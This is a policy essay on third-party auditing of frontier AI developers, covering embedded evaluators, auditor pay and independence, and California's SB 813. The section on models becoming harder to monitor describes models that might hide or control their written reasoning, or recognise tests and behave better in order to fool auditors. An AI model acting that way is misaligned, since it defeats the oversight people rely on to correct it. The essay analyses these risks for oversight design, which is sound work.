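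Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

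On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Each has an agreed scope within the broad subjects of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

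Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published a fuller account in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or duration** | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Subject** | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
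| **Access** | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Limited access covering training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| **Limits on publication** | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requested delays | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Openness about the terms** | METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything | Apollo can explain its conditions and limitations | Transluce will list which requests for access OpenAI refused |

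METR's recent work shows what deeper access can reveal. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. Using figures missing from the public version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

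In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This protects readers from being misled about how complete the review is, but they still can't check the reasoning. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's conclusion but not the evidence for it.

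OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who doubts a manager's decision might well stay quiet as a result. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

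The restriction on models used only inside OpenAI is probably the most serious for the public, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. Transluce will study at least one such model but cannot publish what it finds. The complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee, which gives it some leverage inside the company.

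In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers couldn't use it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

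By Brundage and colleagues' criteria, Transluce's pilot is close to AAL-1 in length and breadth, though it included some of the documents that an AAL-2 audit would. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, although its November review covered only one section of one report. Neither is near AAL-3, because the companies can still limit what the assessors examine or publish.

### Too few auditors, and models that keep changing

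METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. If the twelve companies that had safety frameworks in 2025 each hosted six resident assessors for each of the four risk categories, they would need 288 in total. Many people with the right skills work for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting recent company employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor.

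Money is becoming less of an obstacle for some groups. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also reported two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, so companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share.

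Even a well-staffed audit can go out of date within days or weeks. The hypothetical audit took four months, long enough for a company to replace the model before the report appeared. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, examining training runs and releases as they happen, and automatically monitoring changes in a model's everyday behaviour. This approach requires agreement on which changes are big enough to void a conclusion, since no certificate would last a week if every small update counted. The field has not yet reached that agreement.

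### Models that may become harder to monitor

Models may also become harder to audit. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors read it for signs of deception. Transluce will have access to the raw reasoning, and Apollo will study whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its controls.

Written reasoning may become less useful to auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect future systems to combine several models on problems so complex that the solutions will be hard to understand even when the reasoning is visible. A model might also learn to control what its reasoning shows, or to solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down.

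Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. An AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is honest, but may soon be unable to assume that the model is honest too.

This matters less for the invented audit, where the specialists could see whether the filters stopped a dangerous answer, regardless of the model's reasoning. An auditor assessing loss of control has a harder job, because a model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy or may have detected that it was being tested. The model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to tell which.

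## Can auditors stay independent when the companies pay them?

An auditor who catches a model misbehaving still has to be willing to report it. In most current proposals, the company that built the model chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, so an auditor known for harsh reports could run out of clients.

### A market for regulators

Hadfield and Clark make the fullest case for letting companies choose who oversees them in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and revise them quickly enough. Industry has the skill, but if it writes the rules, voters have no say in how much risk or unfairness is acceptable.

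Hadfield and Clark propose splitting regulation between governments and private regulators. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and may switch to another. The regulator can write requirements, monitor the company and fine it.

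One example concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. To get a licence, a firm would have to convince a group of experts that its testing justifies high confidence in a model's resistance to the best available attacks. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the firms often, and perhaps add numerical limits later.

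Hadfield and Clark want a market for oversight because they expect investors to fund better tools if companies have to buy them. A firm that sells oversight could also hold licences in several countries, each with its own goals. That would give it more customers, and governments wouldn't need to agree on one set of rules.

A company that can choose its private regulator could pick the least strict one. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that missed the required outcome would risk losing its licence. This is a good answer for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes, but a much weaker one for catastrophes. A strict regulator and a lax one could both go ten years without a disaster among their clients, so the government would have to judge their methods instead, which takes the technical skill it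 was short of in the first place.

Hadfield and Clark concede part of this. They say governments would still need their own experts and steady funding, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which came after repeated official warnings that federal oversight was inadequate. They also doubt that a market for regulators can stay competitive if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. Clark helped found Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

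A recent Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a pilot programme, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that these schemes have a design flaw, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

### Bounties and vigilance

If the government paid the auditors, or at least added to their fees, it would still have to decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explore this in *Both eyes open*, using a mathematical model of a regulatory market.

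In the model, each auditor first decides whether to do careful or cursory work. Careful work costs more but catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, while cursory work never catches one. Pairs of AI companies then race to release a new product. A company can always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only when it faces a careful auditor. Cutting corners is faster but risks a disaster, and a company caught doing it must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

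The government can't tell careful auditors from cursory ones, so paying them all the same amount gives them no reason to be careful. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A "bounty" pays an auditor only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if it discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed.

The table gives an auditor's profit when careful work costs 1 more than cursory work and the payment is 1.2, assuming that companies behave safely when the auditor is careful and cut corners otherwise.

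| Payment | Careful auditor | Cursory auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because careful auditors deter companies from cutting corners. The auditors then catch nobody and earn nothing to cover their costs, so they stop being careful, and the companies cut corners again. The vigilant payment rewards an auditor whose clients are safe, whether or not the auditor has caught anyone.

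The payment must exceed *c*/(1 − *d*²) to make careful work worthwhile for the auditor, where *c* is the extra cost of careful work and *d* is the probability that a cursory auditor would still catch an unsafe company. The probability is squared because the auditor keeps the payment only if it catches both unsafe rivals. If cursory work catches no unsafe companies, any payment above *c* is enough. If it catches half of them, the payment must exceed 1.33*c*.

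Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. Bounties changed almost nothing. Vigilant payments made many auditors careful and reduced unsafe behaviour but didn't eliminate it. After every company had been safe for a long time, some auditors became complacent and some companies took advantage.

In the model, safety improves only if careful auditors catch enough offenders to change what companies do and the penalty hurts those caught. Careful auditing can also do harm when the risk is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time, because it delays products that society would rather have sooner. Bova and colleagues find that this worry largely disappears when a disaster would do enough damage to outsiders, for example damage equal to a fifth of what society gains from having the technology early.

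The theoretical model contains no data about real auditors, and one of its assumptions is hard to accept for AI. It assumes that the government, though unable to recognise a careful auditor in advance, can find the violations that an auditor missed. That is plausible for a stolen AI model or a public accident, but if an AI model hides its intentions, government inspectors might miss the same violations as a cursory auditor, who would then keep its money.

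Bounties can also arise unintentionally. Bova and colleagues warn that auditors have a reason to exaggerate violations if exposing them is the main way to win trust and future work. They also expect AI companies to pay more to auditors who seem likely to be lenient, which would make careful work even less profitable by comparison.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors respond to how they are hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a different way of hiring and paying them (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

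Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

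The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
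- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

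Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution when the plant had neither chosen nor paid it, so the improvement wasn't due to better firms joining.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

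The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cut pollution were nearly all the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors in the new system began reporting noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus started, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise that part. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

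### From 473 plants to a handful of companies

The Gujarat result is the best evidence that dishonest auditing can come from the contract rather than from the auditor's character, and there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would be different. The result also shows that honest reports have an effect only if a regulator acts on them. If an AI company faces a maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, an accurate report may not change its behavior much.

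Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments ten days later. An AI regulator could repeat a sample of attacks on a company's filters, if the company kept a copy of the model and filters the auditor tested. But two honest teams might disagree about whether a model would resist human control, and there would be no known answer to check them against.

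The researchers could also score each auditor on many readings. But an AI auditor might produce four major reports a year, and a government might repeat only one of those audits. With so few checks, one unlucky disagreement could make a careful auditor look bad, and a careless auditor could go unnoticed for years.

Changing auditors is also harder for AI companies. A pollution auditor needed about a day for each visit, while even a moderately thorough AI audit takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business.

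Because there are few AI companies, each can put a lot of pressure on an auditor it pays. If an auditor has four clients that pay it equally, losing one costs it a quarter of its income. An auditor funded by donations avoids this problem but still needs the company's permission to enter. But a company that dismisses one of the few respected auditors may struggle to find another, and outsiders will notice. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market may take more care of their reputations, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

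### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had famous reputations to protect. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe the securities were. Three agencies dominated the business, but a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another. Investors and regulators relied on the ratings, and many top-rated securities collapsed when homeowners stopped paying.

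Research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that fees from rated companies distorted credit ratings. One study of a single agency found that the team that monitored securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

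According to Hadfield and Clark, the rating agencies were also protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. An inaccurate rating therefore did an agency little harm until the whole market failed. AI auditing could have the same problem. The worst AI failures may also be rare, so an auditor could earn fees for years before anyone learned whether its judgement was any good.

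In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that customers would pay them upfront. An agency could then collect its fee even if the customer disliked the rating, but the customer still chose which agency to use next time.

### Which remedies would help?

Reformers have proposed several ways to reduce an auditor's dependence on its client. The table compares six of them for a market with few companies and few auditors.

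| Remedy | How it works | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled fees** | Developers pay into a fund, which pays auditors a set rate | A company that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one |
| **Assigned auditors** | A public body picks the auditor | Few may be qualified and free of conflicts |
| **Rotation** | An auditor must leave after a fixed period | Replacements are scarce and need months to learn the company |
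| **Cooling-off periods** | Staff must wait before moving between an auditor and its client | Experts are scarce, and many already work for developers |
| **An auditor of auditors** | A separate body inspects and disciplines auditors | It needs experts of its own |
| **A public registry** | Auditors enrol with the state, and people can report misconduct | The company still chooses and pays |

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposes a registry of this kind, which would help buyers find out who audits AI and whether anyone has complained about them. But Gujarat already had a list of certified auditors, and nearly a third of their readings were false passes.

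Gujarat also had rotation, but a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and each auditor knew that its next client would want leniency too. Rotation can still help, because a new auditor may find what the last one missed, and the outgoing auditor knows this. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it.

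Congress instead put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit oversight board, created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. The law also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. These rules target corruption and personal loyalty, but the company being audited still hires the auditor.

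Pooled fees and assigned auditors deal with that problem directly, and each depends on the other. Duflo and colleagues point out that if plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have shopped for a favourable one even under central payment. If a lottery had assigned the auditors but the fee had been too low, the auditors could still have skipped the measurements. Without re-checks, they could have taken higher pay without doing the work. This is economic reasoning rather than a result of the experiment, but it is a good argument against adopting only the cheapest remedy.

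Assigning auditors would lose some of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market, because auditors would no longer have to win over companies with faster or cheaper methods. A government could keep some competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings held up when another team repeated their work. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the government rather than the company. If only three or four auditors were qualified, the government could let a company object to one with a conflict of interest, such as a contract to build products for a rival, but not to one that had criticised the company.

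A reasonable system for AI would pool the companies' fees, assign auditors for perhaps three years, and re-check a random sample of their work. It would also include a short cooling-off period for lead auditors, but a long one for every technical specialist could leave nobody to do the audits.

### What an IVO could lose under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would license IVOs, lets each company choose its own. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to use one, so an IVO would have few possible clients.

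The bill forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, and California's SB 813 has a similar ban. The bill's section on IVOs contains no such rule and sets no fee, although the Department of Commerce would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. A ban wouldn't remove the main pressure, because a company can pay a critical IVO in full and hire a different one the next year.

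The reporting rules offer better protection. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold it. Each report would have to describe any important limits on the IVO's access. The government could order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one, and Congress would receive a yearly report on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

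Lawsuits would put very little pressure on IVOs, so the main thing an IVO could lose would be its licence. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct was the cause. Nobody could sue it for property damage alone, however large. This protection should make it easier to recruit IVOs, since few organisations could afford to insure against a catastrophe, but it resembles the protection that rating agencies had.

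The government would have to revoke that licence if models the IVO had verified proved unsafe, unless the IVO had reported the defect with an adequate remedy and the models failed because the company didn't apply it. This is close to a vigilant payment, because the IVO keeps its reward unless it misses something.

The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a financial reason to report flaws only if the government is likely enough to discover the ones it hides. Suppose an IVO has four clients, each worth $20 million in future profit, and finds a serious flaw at one of them. If it reports the flaw, there is a 40% chance that the client leaves, an expected loss of $8 million. If it stays silent and the government later discovers the flaw, it loses its licence and all four clients, worth $80 million. Reporting is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. An IVO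 with only one client would lose just $20 million with its licence, so the chance of discovery would have to be above 40%.

If the government learned about flaws only from disasters, its chance of finding a given flaw might be 1%, and both IVOs would profit from staying silent. If it repeated a random fifth of all assessments, as in Gujarat, and found the flaw in 80% of those, the chance would be 16%. That would be enough to deter the larger IVO from staying silent, but not the smaller one. To deter the smaller one, the government would have to repeat more than half of the assessments. The bill allows re-checks but doesn't require any particular number, so the threat of revocation could be a very strong deterrent or almost none, depending on how the department used this power.

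The rule also encourages IVOs to write defensive reports that list every weakness and recommend more than the company will ever do. If the company carries out every recommendation and its model still proves unsafe, the IVO loses its licence, even if no expert could have foreseen the problem.

Two features of the bill limit this. The recommended remedy must have been adequate, so a vague warning isn't a defence. The IVO must also give a signed opinion, within seven days of receiving the company's response, on whether that response is good enough. An IVO that always judged responses inadequate would soon lose its clients. One that approved a response after demanding dozens of trivial changes would have to explain which of them mattered. These limits depend partly on the company's power to dismiss an IVO, which also puts pressure on the IVO to be lenient.

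The rule as written seems more likely to produce long reports than rigorous ones, unless re-checks are frequent. Such a severe penalty may also be hard to use. If only three IVOs have licences, officials might prefer to overlook a failure, because revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor. Bova and colleagues worry instead that the penalty will discourage participation, since few organisations will want a business that one missed violation could destroy.

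Gujarat's pay scale suggests a better approach. The least accurate auditors earned a third less than the most accurate, a penalty small enough to apply every year. The Department of Commerce could reduce an IVO's workload or fees when re-checks contradicted its findings. It could count false alarms as well as missed dangers, so that IVOs would also be penalized for padding their reports. It could reserve revocation for IVOs that concealed a defect or ignored their own methods. To allow this, Congress would have to change the clause that makes revocation automatic, and protect an IVO that had done careful work but missed a danger nobody knew how to detect.

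## Should a completed audit protect a company in court?

The threat of a penalty may keep auditors careful, but where audits are voluntary, companies also need a reason to hire an auditor. Lawmakers can give them one by making audited companies harder to sue. This protection could be very valuable to companies, but it would come partly at the expense of people injured by AI.

### Four strengths of protection

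Someone who sues over an accident usually has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A law can let an audit affect such a case in four main ways.

| Form | What the company has to show | What the injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Immunity** | That the law covers it | Very little, unless an exception applies |
| **Affirmative defence** | Certain facts named in the law | Dispute those facts |
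| **Rebuttable presumption** | That it passed the audit | Offer evidence that it was careless anyway |
| **Evidence only** | Nothing in particular | Argue the case as usual, while the court decides how much the audit matters |

Legal labels can mislead about how much protection a company gets. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true, so its strength depends on which facts the company has to prove. If the company must prove that its safeguards met a demanding standard, the trial will still be about safety, but if it only has to produce a certificate, the defence is close to immunity.

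Presumptions also vary in strength. A strong one stands unless the injured person persuades the court that it is wrong, while a weak one disappears once there is some evidence against it. A weak presumption changes almost nothing in a negligence case, because the injured person already has to offer evidence of carelessness.

### What protection does to a company's incentives

Suppose an AI product has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million a year. The victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court if the company had no audit, a 30% chance if it could cite one, and no chance if the audit gave it immunity. The company could halve the chance of harm with a precaution costing $1 million a year.

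| | No audit | Audit as evidence | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected liability per year** | $5 million | $3 million | $0 |
| **Liability that the precaution saves** | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $0 |

The precaution costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is well worth its cost to society. The company profits from it in the first two cases, but under immunity it would spend the $1 million and save nothing. Even the milder protection weakens the company's incentive. If the precaution cost $2 million, the company would take it without an audit but not with one.

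An auditor could solve this problem by refusing to certify the company until it took the precaution. Without an audit, the company's cheapest option is to spend $1 million on the precaution and face $2.5 million of expected liability, so it would pay up to $3.5 million a year for immunity, including the audit and everything the auditor required. But it would have no legal reason to do anything the auditor didn't require, so the auditor would decide how careful the company had to be. In most current proposals, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

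An audit that only counts as evidence is worth much less. The audited company would spend $1 million on the precaution and face $1.5 million of expected liability, for a total of $2.5 million, so the audit would save it $1 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. On the invented figures for the company, the benefit in court would pay for a limited audit but would at best just cover a moderate one.

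The example leaves out legal fees and treats the victims' chances of winning as fixed. In a real negligence case, a company that had taken the precaution should be more likely to win. That gives companies another reason to be careful wherever courts still examine what they did.

### California's certification shield

In March 2025, California Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813 with a plan for certifying AI, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

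Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, saw the shield as a fair exchange. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* that companies would volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care and receive some legal protection in return. He accepted that certified products would still carry some risk, but expected it to be lower than the industry norm.

The argument for protecting audited companies in court is stronger if negligence law gives them little guidance. Courts have decided few cases about advanced AI, so a developer can't easily tell what a judge will consider reasonable care, and it may find out only years after an accident. A certifier could tell the company beforehand what is expected of it. A voluntary scheme also has to offer companies something in return, or those most in need of inspection will stay away.

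The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described the shield as "near total immunity". It gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The bill's only penalty would fall on the certifier, which could lose its designation.

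The shield might have discouraged companies from looking for faults. It protected both the developer and businesses that used a certified product, and a business that investigated a danger would be creating evidence that any later harm was intentional. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute added that a developer would keep its protection even after the attorney general began removing the certifier's designation.

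The certifiers' independence was also in doubt. Each would audit itself for ties to the industry and report the result to the attorney general. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, including itself, so it hoped to sell the certificates that would bring immunity.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. A shield would therefore matter most when the standard was poor. These lawyers earn their living from such cases, but their argument is good. It is weaker against Fathom's wish for predictability, because a company that follows a good standard still can't be sure a court will agree.

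At the end of April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Businesses using the developer's product would no longer share the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the presumption could be overcome by admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. On a plain reading, the presumption was weak and may have given developers very little protection.

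The same analysis warned that the presumption might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complicated, at a cost of about $10,500 a day in court. The committee shelved the bill in May.

### A law that lets courts consider audits

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the legal protection. The new version proposed a state AI Standards and Safety Commission that would designate IVOs. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the plan lacked "clear incentives" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

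By June the commission's main job was to write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more advanced one for systems that went substantially beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney accepted several amendments for the committee's 1 July hearing, including a new clause on how courts should treat audits.

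On 24 August he removed the commission and the two tiers. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate approved the changes by 39 to 0, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, along with AB 1405, which creates the state registry of AI auditors.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs and what would disqualify them. Under Section 8898.4, no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

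Over about eighteen months of amendments, California replaced an affirmative defence that came close to immunity with the weakest form of protection in the table. The resulting clause may change little in law, because courts could probably have considered a relevant audit anyway.

It's also unclear whom the clause will help. It refers to an audit that "has been performed" but doesn't require the company to have done well. If an auditor found a dangerous fault and the company ignored it, the report could be an injured person's best evidence against the company.

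Suppose a good report lowers the victims' chance of winning to 30%, as before, but a bad one raises it to 70%. Without the precaution, the company's expected liability is then $3 million after a good report and $7 million after a bad one, compared with $5 million if it avoids the audit. It would expect to gain from an audit only if it thought a good report was more than 50% likely, and the auditor's fee would raise that threshold. Companies confident in their safeguards would therefore tend to volunteer, while those with doubts would tend not to. Buyers could learn something from whether a company chose to be audited, but the riskiest companies would go unexamined.

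A company might also pressure an auditor not to put the worst findings in writing. American evidence law addresses a similar problem by generally barring an injured person from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Legislators could apply the same idea to audits by keeping a fault out of evidence if the company reported and fixed it promptly, but admitting any fault it had ignored.

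### Could a voluntary audit become compulsory in practice?

The consumer lawyers feared that audits would protect companies too well, while the Business Software Alliance worries that companies will feel forced to buy them. If the law requires courts to consider audits, a company may get one mainly to avoid explaining to a jury why it didn't. The Alliance also objects that the law doesn't specify how a standard becomes "identified", so nobody can be sure which audits will count.

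In a letter of 25 August, it asked legislators to specify that going without an audit could not on its own establish negligence, but they didn't add this provision.

A 1932 ruling suggests that the concern is realistic. A federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios and their crews missed the weather reports. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A future court could take the same view of an AI company that saved $1 million by skipping an audit and then caused $500 million of harm.

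Whether such pressure would be bad depends on the quality of the audits. The public would benefit if companies felt obliged to let competent outsiders examine their systems, but would gain little if companies could just get a certificate from the least demanding IVO. The Alliance is right that the law sets few firm qualifications for IVOs, so the agency's criteria will matter more than the clause about courts.

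OpenAI is a member of the Alliance but supported the bill. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that it would rather have federal rules for assessments, but that California could help develop a national system while Congress delayed. He said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to back some bills it had not endorsed before. OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing this one, because it did so after the bill had passed, on the day Newsom signed it, and the law doesn't require developers to do anything.

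### What the suits against OpenAI suggest

OpenAI has good reason to care about legal protection. Florida sued it in June 2026, the attorneys general of eight other states sued in October, and California sued in November. It also faces more than a dozen private suits. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

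The 2025 version of SB 813 would have helped OpenAI in only some of these cases. It covered claims for personal injury and property damage, and the judiciary committee warned in its analysis that the bill could stop a family from suing over a certified chatbot that encouraged a suicide. But it might not have blocked claims by states, a company's most powerful opponents, that OpenAI deceived the public.

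An audit could still help OpenAI defend itself against a claim of deception. If the company said that its safeguards worked and an independent auditor had confirmed this beforehand, a state would find it harder to prove that OpenAI misled anyone. If the auditor had found that they didn't work, OpenAI could have corrected its advertising. No audit could yet qualify for special treatment under SB 813, because California has not had time to identify any standards.

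Companies also continue to seek legal protection that has little to do with audits. In April 2026 an OpenAI representative testified for a bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. She argued in part that inconsistent state rules made a single federal framework necessary. A company that can get protection by lobbying has less reason to undergo an audit in exchange for it.

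California legislators have also tried to remove one defence through AB 316, which prohibits a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Losing this defence could significantly hurt a company whose agents break into other people's computers without instructions.

### Ohio's cybersecurity law

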